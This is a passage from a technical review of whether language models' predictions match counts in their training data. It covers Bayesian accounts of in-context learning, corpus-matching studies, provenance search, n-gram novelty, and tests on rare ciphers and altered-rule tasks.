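The best attempt to extend the statistical-match claim to new contexts is the theory of in-context learning in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt is unlike most text in the training corpus, where a biography goes from a person's name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

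In their theory, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs which tokens tend to follow which. To predict the next token well, a model has to work out from the text so far which concept it is probably dealing with. The ideal prediction considers each concept in turn and weights it by its probability given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

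The worked examples in a prompt are evidence about the concept. If each example is four times as probable under "biography" as under the nearest rival, five examples favour "biography" by a factor of about a thousand, and the prediction from "biography" dominates the sum. The awkward joins between examples are misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that if each example adds more information about the right concept than the joins take away, the ideal predictor's top answer is correct once there are enough examples. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

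On this account, "Polish" follows from the training distribution even if the prompt has never occurred before, which is an improvement over counting strings. Contexts now count as alike if the same concept probably produced them. But the theory requires documents to have been generated in this way, the right concept to be among those in the training data, and the model to fit the training distribution exactly. Researchers can make the first two conditions true in an artificial corpus, but nobody has a list of the concepts behind a real one.

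Their experiments show what happens when some of these conditions fail. They trained small networks on about ten million tokens generated from five concepts. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and did better with more of them. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, or when the prompts came from concepts outside the original five. Validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) also predicted accuracy poorly. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer with a loss of 1.33 answered 85% of prompts correctly, while an LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 answered 96%.

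### Rare contexts

A good objection to the argument from aⁿbⁿ is that a realistic source of text gives almost any string some probability. An artificial language can forbid strings outright, but the web contains typing errors, code, poetry and random keystrokes. If every string has some probability, then every context has some weight in the loss, and only one set of predictions attains the exact minimum. Reizinger and colleagues accept this but answer that no real model attains the exact minimum, and that models extremely close to it can still lack an important ability.

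They prove it for in-context learning, in the setting that Xie and colleagues had used. They start with the ideal predictor, which learns from prompts, and construct a second predictor that differs only on texts that have the form of a prompt with n worked examples. On those texts, the second predictor moves just enough probability from the best answer to the second best to make the second best the most probable. It therefore gets every such prompt wrong. The KL divergence between the two predictors is at most a constant, roughly log 2, times the probability that the source produces a text of that form. That probability shrinks exponentially as n grows, because such texts need a separator at exactly the right place after every example. If each additional example at least halves it, the divergence with 20 examples is below one millionth. For any tolerance, however small, there is a prompt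 length at which the divergence falls within it.

The proof has two limits. The damaged predictor depends on the prompt length, so one that fails at 20 examples may work perfectly at 19. There is also no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a predictor. The theorem shows that a model can fit the distribution almost perfectly and still be unable to learn from prompts, so something besides the close fit must explain why real models can.

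Low average loss is good evidence that a model predicts well on kinds of context that are common as a group, even if each instance is new. Questions about train times are probably such a group. Nearly all long contexts are individually rare, but together they make up almost the whole corpus, so a model that mishandled most of them would have a very high loss. Low loss is weak evidence about kinds of context that are rare as a group. If a group accounts for one in a billion of the model's predictions, a loss 10 higher than it should be on each one raises the average by only 0.00000001. An unusual request from a user, or a deliberately constructed one, may well belong to such a group.

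*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising next-token loss leads to models whose text a test with limited computing power can't distinguish from the training distribution, even over long passages. This is a strong guarantee, but it applies to text typical of the distribution, and users choose their own prompts, which may not be typical. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) identifies coverage as the important thing pretraining has to provide for post-training to succeed. Coverage is roughly whether the model gives good answers enough probability for later training to find and strengthen them. Next-token training improves coverage, and can do so faster than it improves cross-entropy on new data. Cross-entropy can be a nearly useless predictor of performance after post-training.

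Two pretrained models can have the same output probabilities on every possible input and still have different parameters. Reizinger and colleagues point out that post-training them on identical data can then make their outputs diverge. No test of the pretrained models' outputs would have revealed the difference in parameters.

### What chooses among the solutions

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into four components: the data, the architecture, the task that the loss defines, and the learning rule, which includes the random starting weights. When the data and the loss allow several solutions, the architecture and the learning rule determine which one the system learns. This effect is called "inductive bias", but the term doesn't specify which solutions are favoured, so theorists have tried to identify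 them.

Simplicity is the usual candidate for what determines a model's predictions where the training objective leaves them open. Mészáros and colleagues describe an ideal reasoner that considers every computable way of predicting text, gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs, and updates the weights on the training data. In the classical version of this idea, enough data overwhelms the initial weights. For prompts of probability zero it never does, because many programs continue to fit the data equally well, so the preference for shorter ones still determines the prediction. This ideal can't be computed, but their transformer showed some sign of a similar preference. It first learned to put a's before b's, which they consider the simpler rule, and only later learned to match the number of a's and b's.

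Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the idea into numerical predictions. In one of their settings, each training sequence consists of draws from one of a fixed set of urns, and the model predicts the next ball. Suppose there are two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and the first ten draws are six red and four blue. A memorising predictor considers only the two known urns. The draws very probably came from the first, so it gives red a 76% chance. A generalising predictor treats every mixture as possible and gives red 58%. If the balls come from a new urn with 60% red, the generalising predictor is much closer. On the training data, however, the memorising predictor almost always has the lower loss.

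The transformers nonetheless often behaved like the generalising predictor, especially when there were many urns. With a moderate number of urns they did so early in training and later drifted towards memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues account for this with a formula for the balance between the two:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × (advantage in loss) − (penalty for extra complexity)

Here N is the amount of training. The complexity penalty rises with the number of urns because the memorising predictor has to store them all. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data. They fitted three constants, α and γ in the formula and a third that sets the size of the penalty. The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn setting, including for combinations of training time and number of urns that they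 had not used in the fitting. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of urns. A good data-based explanation of behaviour on new input might look like this, with one term for fit to the data and another for the learner's preferences. The formula covers settings in which only two strategies matter, and the researchers have not yet extended the formula itself from sequences like those in training to sequences from new urns.

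Other recent work on the Bayesian account is consistent with this. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer trained on 12.8 million generated prompts came very close to the ideal Bayesian predictor in a controlled setting. But *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) notes that earlier theories of this kind mostly consider test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model that has learned a shortcut to Bayesian inference is efficient on familiar families of tasks and inherits the assumptions in its training mixture.

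The trade-off between simplicity and loss doesn't explain everything. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial world with two separate groups of entities. The training text stated single facts about both groups, such as "the mother of a is b" and "the birthplace of b is ...", but combined two facts ("the birthplace of the mother of a is c") only for the first group. The test was to combine facts about the second group. A model can fit the training text either by memorising the combined sentences or by looking up one fact and then the other. No combined sentence in the corpus is about the second group, so the count ratio gives the test question a probability of zero and leaves the answer undefined.

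An ordinary eight-layer transformer never got more than 1.2% of these questions right. Zhang and Chen then designed networks that feed the intermediate entity, b, back in as if it were an input token. When they trained one version to predict only the final answers, its average accuracy was 99% at the end of training. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers do with language models, its average accuracy peaked at 78% and then fell to 49% by the end of training.

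Reproducing the training frequencies gives a lower loss than treating both groups alike, by an amount the researchers could calculate exactly. To test whether this advantage caused the fall in accuracy, they replaced the training targets at the uncertain positions with ones that favoured neither group. The average peak accuracy rose to 93%, but accuracy still fell afterwards, to 58%. At that stage the models could still recall both facts, but they had partly lost the ability to use the second one in a combined question. It is not known why this happens.

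## Comparing a model's predictions with counts in its training text

Real models don't reach the minimum of the training loss, so researchers have to measure how closely a model's predictions follow its corpus. They can count what follows a context in the corpus and compare the proportions with the model's probabilities. This requires the model, its whole corpus and a fast way to search it. Companies often keep their training data secret, so most of this work uses open models, especially the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. The Pile contains about 330 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and email.

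### Contexts that the corpus contains

Izzo makes the most direct comparison, using Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The measure of disagreement is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the corpus continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat" 70% of the time and "sofa" 30%, and a model gives "mat" 60%, "sofa" 30% and "rug" 10%. The distance is then 0.1.

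Because most contexts in the corpus are long strings that occur only once, Izzo drew 83,963 contexts of one to 64 tokens, spread over bands of length and frequency. For 20% of them, the distance between the model's predictions and the corpus counts was at most 0.0056, an almost perfect match. Agreement generally improved with model size and training. The 20% figure applies only to this sample, which has a much larger share of frequent contexts than ordinary text.

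Here are some of the best and worst matches for a 12-billion-parameter model. The two middle columns express Izzo's entropy figures as the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same entropy.

| Context | Occurrences | Options in the corpus | Options in the model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ref-type="supplementary-` | 6,402,143 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| `-type="table-fn` | 5,380,615 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
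| `@Expose private String` | 14,151 | 310 | 1,000 | 0.79 |
| there are some pretty serious challenges, like | 1 | 1 | 470 | 1.00 |

The first two are fragments of markup, and much of the best agreement is on similar templates and code. The last is an ordinary phrase that occurs once, so the count gives a probability of 1 to whatever came next. The model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, which is more sensible because people could continue the phrase in many ways. In the tenth of the sample with the worst agreement, the median context occurs only twice. The statistical-match claim fails for these contexts, but mainly because one or two occurrences are too few to show what people tend to write.

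The Java code in the third row is harder to explain. The next token begins a variable name, and 14,151 occurrences should be enough to learn which names are common. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the match was worse when continuations in the corpus varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model. The match was better for longer contexts, and Izzo suggests that a longer input may let a transformer express more kinds of distribution.

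Another likely reason is that models seldom have to predict from a short context alone. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares two small models trained on the same children's stories. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other could use only one token of context. The second matched the counts for single-token contexts much more closely. In ordinary training, the code before `@Expose` usually helps to predict the variable's name, so a model gains little from learning to predict the name from those few tokens alone.

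Some of the disagreement is due to chance in training. Izzo compared copies of a model trained on the same corpus but with different starting weights and a different order of training data. At 70 million parameters, the copies differed more from each other, on average, than from the counts. At the two larger sizes in this comparison, the copies were closer to each other than to the counts. A departure from the counts that the copies share can't be due to chance, so it must come from inductive bias or from patterns in the data that exact counts miss. Izzo also tested one possible cause in the architecture, the limited range of distributions that a transformer's last layer can produce. With this limit alone, the model could have matched the counts much more closely on the sample.

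Izzo's comparison leaves out contexts that the corpus doesn't contain, so it can't show how a chatbot handles a question whose exact wording is new. It also covers only one token at a time, in pretrained models much smaller than current commercial ones.

### Choosing among rules for new contexts

*Infini-gram* (2024), the search engine that Izzo used, handles new contexts with the simplest fallback rule, which is to drop tokens from the left. With 5 trillion tokens to search, it predicts the next token correctly 47% of the time. That is high for a method that only counts, and it shows how much ordinary text repeats earlier text.

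Nguyen tried a larger family of rules. A rule can keep a token of the context, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. In "the otter sat on the", for example, a rule can keep "otter" and replace "sat" with a wildcard. Contexts of up to seven tokens allow 378 distinct rules.

One of Nguyen's examples comes from a story in which a character called Roxy "loved to climb". To predict the word after "loved to", the rule keeps the full stop before the name and replaces the name with a wildcard (written *):

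p(word) = count(". * loved to" + word) / count(". * loved to")

If the pattern occurred 1,000 times in the training stories and "play" came next 300 times, the rule would give "play" a probability of 0.3. In the real training stories, "play" is the most common next word, and it was also the model's top prediction, although the next word in this story is "climb". The rule matches relevant text even if no training story mentions Roxy.

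Nguyen trained a model of 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one of 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. For each token of some held-out text, Nguyen searched for the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, measured by the largest difference in probability for any one token. The best rule had the same top token as the model 79% of the time for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia. With total variation distance as the measure, the figures are 78% and 65%, and the average distance between the best rule and the model is 0.27 for TinyStories and 0.39 for Wikipedia. So a rule with the same top token as the model may still give other tokens different probabilities.

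The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. If the set had one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty, some rule would always agree with the model's top token, and we would learn nothing about the model. Nguyen discusses this case and shows that the real rules are informative about the model, since adding more of them also reduces the distance between the full distributions.

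Nguyen nonetheless calls the result a description, not an explanation. A description only requires that some available rule come close to each prediction, while an explanation would give reasons why a particular rule applies, so that one could name it in advance. The fallback rule, which uses the longest match up to seven tokens, is set in advance, and it agrees with the model's top token only 57% of the time for TinyStories and 44% for Wikipedia. Much of the higher agreement therefore comes from using the model's own answer to choose the rule. In the otter example, the procedure could find a good match whether the model said "mat" or "riverbank", without showing why the model preferred that word.

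Nguyen found that when five copies of a model, trained on the same data in different orders, give similar predictions for a context, some rule usually describes those predictions well, even if the context is rare. This agreement helps identify when a rule will work, but checking for it requires running the models, so it is not yet a prediction from the data alone.

### Phases of training and kinds of task

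Using the same formula for every word avoids having to choose a rule for each prediction. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) combined three quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the context, as measured by word vectors. They fitted the weights separately for each of 1,418 model instances, most of them snapshots of models at different points in training. The test words came from sentences outside the training data.

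Early in training, the models' predictions followed the frequencies of single words. They then moved towards the frequencies of two-word sequences, then three-word ones, and so on up to five, the longest the researchers tested. These phases came in the same order in transformers of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. Larger models moved further from the single-word frequencies than smaller ones.

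The formula accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that a model gave to the test words. This peak came early in training, when the models were mostly predicting common words. The fit then declined, most of all for the largest Pythia models, which by then were doing better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. After the first steps of training, the formula always accounted for at least half of the variance, which is a lot for three simple quantities, but the rest may include much of what makes a large model useful.

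The formula also fitted about as well when the researchers swapped the two corpora they used for word counts, the Pile and OpenWebText. The result is therefore good evidence that models pick up regularities common to a lot of English text, but weaker evidence that any particular model's predictions match the statistics of its own training text.

The strength of the match also depends on the task. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases with related meanings, one in a question and one in its answer, and counted how many documents in the Pile contained both. They tested whether Pythia models gave higher probabilities to answer phrases that were more likely according to the counts. For TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, the rank correlation reached 0.35 or slightly more and grew with model size. For the knowledge questions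 in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, it was above 0.25 but shrank as models grew. It was not significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

It makes sense that how often the corpus states something matters more for recalling a fact than for solving a problem. But Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of a correlation between a model's predictions and counts in its training text, so a model that follows some other statistic, or is just bad at the task, also counts as generalising. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so their results there can't show much about how a model that is good at mathematics solves such problems.

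The larger models translated better for languages with more matching phrase pairs in the Pile, but the probabilities they gave to particular phrases didn't track the counts. An ability can therefore come from the training data even when the output probabilities don't match the statistics of that data, at least as measured by these counts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models transfer translation skill between languages.

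### Searching for the output itself

One can test the copying claim by searching the corpus for the output's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all their training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It highlights the parts of a reply that occur word for word in those documents.

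Reading through trillions of tokens for every phrase would take too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. The tool finds a phrase in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The same lookup gives the longest partial match. If the corpus doesn't contain "sat on the otter", the search ends where the phrase would be, perhaps between "sat on the mat" and "sat on the sofa". No entry shares a longer opening with the phrase than the closer match of these two neighbours, so the longest match is "sat on the".

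OLMoTrace looks for matches in the training text from every position in the reply and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the matches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, which favours long matches and rare words, and displays up to ten documents for each. In tests, it took 4.46 seconds on average for replies averaging 458 tokens.

The developers warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true. In one of their examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a mathematics contest, and one line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, also appears in the post-training data. The model may have copied the line, but it might also have produced the same line by working out the answer, because this is a standard way to write the calculation. The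 documents can also be only loosely related to the conversation. Across 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated the first document shown as relevant 63% of the time.

Matches may also fall outside the part of the output that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to an OLMo model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. This may be partly because a decision takes few words.

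A better test of whether a model needed a text is to train the model again without it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token sequences from the training data that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of the sequences. For many of these, the data still contained near-copies or shorter fragments. Others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the sequence. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the sequences before training, the model completed about 1% of them.

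The same experiment shows why a failed search doesn't prove that an output is original. Searching the filtered data for one of those 50-token sequences would find nothing, even when the model had learned it from a near-copy. The researchers could also teach a model to reproduce a chosen text by fine-tuning it on data that contained only shorter pieces of that text. Exact search is also easy to defeat by accident. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks the match into short fragments that many programs share, and OLMoTrace then no longer ranks the true source first. Rewording a sentence could have the same effect.

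### How much generated text is new

Searches like these can also measure how much of a model's writing is new. The usual method is to check whether each n-gram in the output, a sequence of n consecutive tokens or words, occurs in the corpus. The results need a comparison with human writing because they depend on length: nearly all single tokens occur in the corpus, and almost no sequence of 100 tokens should. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), an early study, found that most sequences of five or more words from small models were new. For sequences longer than six words, a larger share was new in the models' text than in the human text.

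*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) found the opposite for long sequences, using a larger model, Pythia-12B, and a much larger corpus, the Pile. A quarter of the documents held out from the Pile shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, so using them as the human baseline would have made people's writing look heavily copied. The researchers instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected.

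| Length of sequence | New in Pythia-12B's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Most of the model's longer sequences were new, so the copying claim is false for most of this text. But the model copied more than people did. Its longest match with the corpus was 376 tokens, compared with 66 for the human text. Many of the copied passages were software licences and boilerplate code, including a 64-token piece of the Apache License that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Larger Pythia models also copied more than smaller ones.

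The amount of copying depends partly on how the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities. When Merrill and colleagues made it always choose the most probable token, the share of ten-token sequences that were new fell from 93% to 69%. The model's probabilities for any given context did not change, so a count of copied text reflects the method of choosing tokens as well as what the model has learned.

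Post-training can also change how much of a model's output is new. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared lines of poetry written by two versions of OLMo-7B. In the pretrained version's lines, 41% of the 5-grams were new, compared with 71% for the post-trained version. The figure for lines by people was 36%, perhaps because some of those lines were already on the web. The comparison used one pair of models, so post-training may affect others differently.

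New text can also be nonsense. Padmakumar and colleagues found that drawing less probable tokens made OLMo's text more novel but, beyond a certain point, lowered its quality. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) therefore used people's judgements of whether an expression makes sense and suits its context, as well as whether it seems new.

A high share of new long sequences doesn't rule out stitching either, because joining two familiar phrases creates new sequences at the join. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared chatbots' answers to ordinary requests with text on the web. In the most extreme cases, nearly 100% of an answer matched existing text, often in pieces from several sources, so the whole answer may not appear in any one of them.

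## Testing models on rare, altered and new problems

Researchers test whether a model can handle unfamiliar problems by comparing its accuracy on problems that are about equally hard but not equally common in the training data. This is a more direct test than measuring the share of new n-grams in its output, since new text can be wrong. If a chatbot gets train times right because it saw many similar questions with their answers, its accuracy should fall as the question or the answer gets rarer in the training data. Rarity should matter much less if the chatbot uses a procedure that works for any time.

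The gap in accuracy is easy to measure but harder to interpret. Common problems are often also easier, and most companies don't publish the data that would show which problems are common. A model could also use a general procedure but make more slips with rare material, as people do.

### Rare numbers and rare ciphers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each number below 100 occurs in the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the products right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth, although even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times. It was over 20 points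 more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23.

The gap was smaller on tasks the model did well. It got 88% of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. With eight examples in the prompt, it got 99.6% of decade-to-year conversions right, with no gap. That conversion only requires adding a zero, so the model may have learned the rule, though Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing. They make no causal claim about any of these results. Numbers like 10, 20 and 50 are common in text and also easy to multiply by. A correlation can't separate those two advantages.

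An experimenter can separate them by setting the frequency. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers mixed examples of two special tasks into pretraining text at rates they chose. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Frequency therefore affects what a model learns, but the effect depends on the model's size. This makes a gap in GPT-J poor evidence about a much larger model.

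In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived their predictions from the training task, next-token prediction (also called autoregression). They predicted that a system that learns to predict internet text should do better on tasks that appear often in that text. It should also do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

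McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. "Stay here" becomes "fgnl urer" with a shift of 13 and "uvca jgtg" with a shift of 2. Decoding means moving each letter back by the shift. The method is the same for all 25 shifts, but some shifts are much more common online than others. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example. These are the three most common shifts in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used because they couldn't search GPT-4's own training data.

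They gave GPT-4 the same 100 sentences from a news site in each cipher, told it the shift and showed it one example.

| Shift | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | about 50% |
| Any other | under 3% |

A general procedure for shifting letters would work as well for a shift of 2 as for shifts of 1 and 3, so GPT-4 was not using one when it answered directly. Its wrong answers were often fluent. With a shift of 12, the correct answer to one problem was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," and GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common there, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mixture of documents from C4.

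"Embers of Autoregression" estimates that web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. To check whether sorting backwards is just harder, the paper also tested lists of numbers, for which web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

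The probability of the answer mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a scrambled order. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | coded text) is proportional to p(coded text | answer) × p(answer)

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct word "jungle" over "bridge" by 4 to 1, but "bridge" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. The product favours "bridge" by 5 to 1, so the model gets the word wrong. If better decoding favoured "jungle" by 1,000 to 1, "jungle" would win by 50 to 1. The formula describes the problem the model faces, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors separately.

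On this account the model does decode, but not well enough to outweigh its bias toward probable answers. A person reading a smudged letter also guesses the likelier word. So if a model does better when the correct answer is more probable, that isn't evidence that it lacks a procedure for the task, though it does help predict which answers will be wrong. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, and they mostly used plain prompts, which don't show the best a model can do.

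### The same tests on later models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early reasoning model. Developers use rewards to train such models to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the same tests as GPT-4, and the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. GPT-4 had formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%.

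When nearly every answer is right, however, a test can't show much difference in accuracy, so the researchers made the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially more accurate at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On the cipher, it did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answers were likely sentences, but worse with 12 when they were less likely. It got nearly all the second-letter acronyms right, but wrote far more tokens before answering. The effect of answer probability remained large, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

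Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested 20 model configurations on all 25 shifts, using single seven-letter words. With a short request to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B got 0.8% right, GPT-4o 79.5% and o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, 98.4% at its highest setting. At 25 words per shift, o3-mini made ten errors in 625 words. Even if all ten fell on the 22 less common shifts, it would have got 98% of those words right, whereas GPT-4 had decoded fewer than 3% of sentences on those shifts. A different prompt cut o3-mini's score to 25%, mostly because it gave answers in the wrong format, so a low score on such a test can be misleading.

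The well-known result that a model could handle cipher shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2 is therefore out of date for good reasoning models. These models may still be less accurate when the answer is unlikely. Chen and colleagues' test doesn't measure this because it used only likely words, and o3-mini is well behind the best models of late 2026.

Rare words still make some recent models less accurate on tests of grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones and varies how common their words are. For one passive construction, seven pretrained models on average preferred the grammatical sentence in 80% of pairs with common words and 66% of pairs with the rarest. For another construction, involving "there", they did slightly better with the rarest words, 89% against 86%. But when six of the models had to answer yes or no about that construction, their accuracy fell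 from 89% to 76%. The paper attributes the effects to a mixture of causes, such as whether a model knows that a particular rare verb allows the construction, and warns against reading them as purely a loss of grammatical knowledge. This seems right, since even someone with excellent grammar can't be sure whether a verb they have never seen has a passive.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Another kind of test keeps the logic of a task but changes a rule that nearly all examples of it share. The train-time problem on a planet with fifty-minute hours is a test of this kind. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 of them. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 46 + 35 is 81. In base 9, 6 + 5 makes one nine with two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 82. Other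 tests swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game, or used a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero.

GPT-4 and three other models of early 2023 consistently did worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check that a model had understood the change, the researchers also asked it an easier question, such as what number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still failed more of the main problems than it did under the usual rules. How common a base is again mattered more than how close it is to 10. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the usual and changed rules but didn't close it.

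Despite their paper's title, Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The models usually did better than chance under the changed rules, and the best models on the ordinary tasks were mostly the best on the altered ones too. They also note that the altered tasks may be harder in themselves. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and musicians often transpose a melody by first recalling it in the usual key, which adds a step.

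"Reciting" is also a poor description of one possible cause of the failures, a procedure that always carries at ten. A model using it would fail in base 9 without having memorised any sums. Wu and colleagues found that as the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, and they take this as a sign of memorisation. A well-practised procedure for base 10 explains the result at least as well, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and a corpus is unlikely to contain most of those sums.

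*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, makes smaller changes. It turns school mathematics problems into templates, so that a tester can change the names and numbers or add a remark that doesn't affect the answer, such as that five of the apples were small. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, cite it as evidence that irrelevant changes could greatly lower the accuracy of leading models. This is more damaging than a failure in base 9, because a procedure that works for ordinary problems ought to work when the names are different or a remark is added. But the finding is about models from before the current generation, and a later model has to be tested before anyone can apply the finding to it.

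Some later models had related weaknesses. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two fairly small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning. When a problem's premises contradicted well-known facts, the larger model's accuracy fell from 75% to 41% and the smaller one's from 64% to 36%. The paper concludes that models "consistently" recite what they have memorized in such cases. That word is too strong for a model that still got 41% right, unless many of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

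### The "mirage" dispute

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a chain of thought helps a model go beyond its training data. They trained models from scratch on a small artificial task where they controlled all the data. The inputs are strings of letters, and there are two operations. One shifts each letter by 13 places in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the intermediate string and the answer.

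A model got everything right on combinations of operations it had trained on. The researchers then trained one on three of the four combinations and tested it on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. It got the whole solution right 0.01% of the time, although its written reasoning was correct. Models also failed on strings one letter longer or shorter than those in training.

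Another test produced the opposite mistake. A model trained to do the two operations in one order was asked to do them in the other, and it always gave the right answer but always wrote the wrong steps. It had used the order it knew, and the result was still right because APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order. Correctness in either the steps or the answer is therefore only weak evidence of correctness in the other.

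Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiments show that small models can learn the parts of a task without learning to combine them, much as Zhang and Chen's transformer could recall single facts but not chain them. But in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the model quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the additional training data. This suggests that the model already had most of what it needed, which makes the failure look less deep.

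They also prove a theorem, which roughly says:

loss on new problems ≤ training loss + 2 × (largest possible loss) × (distance between the two distributions)

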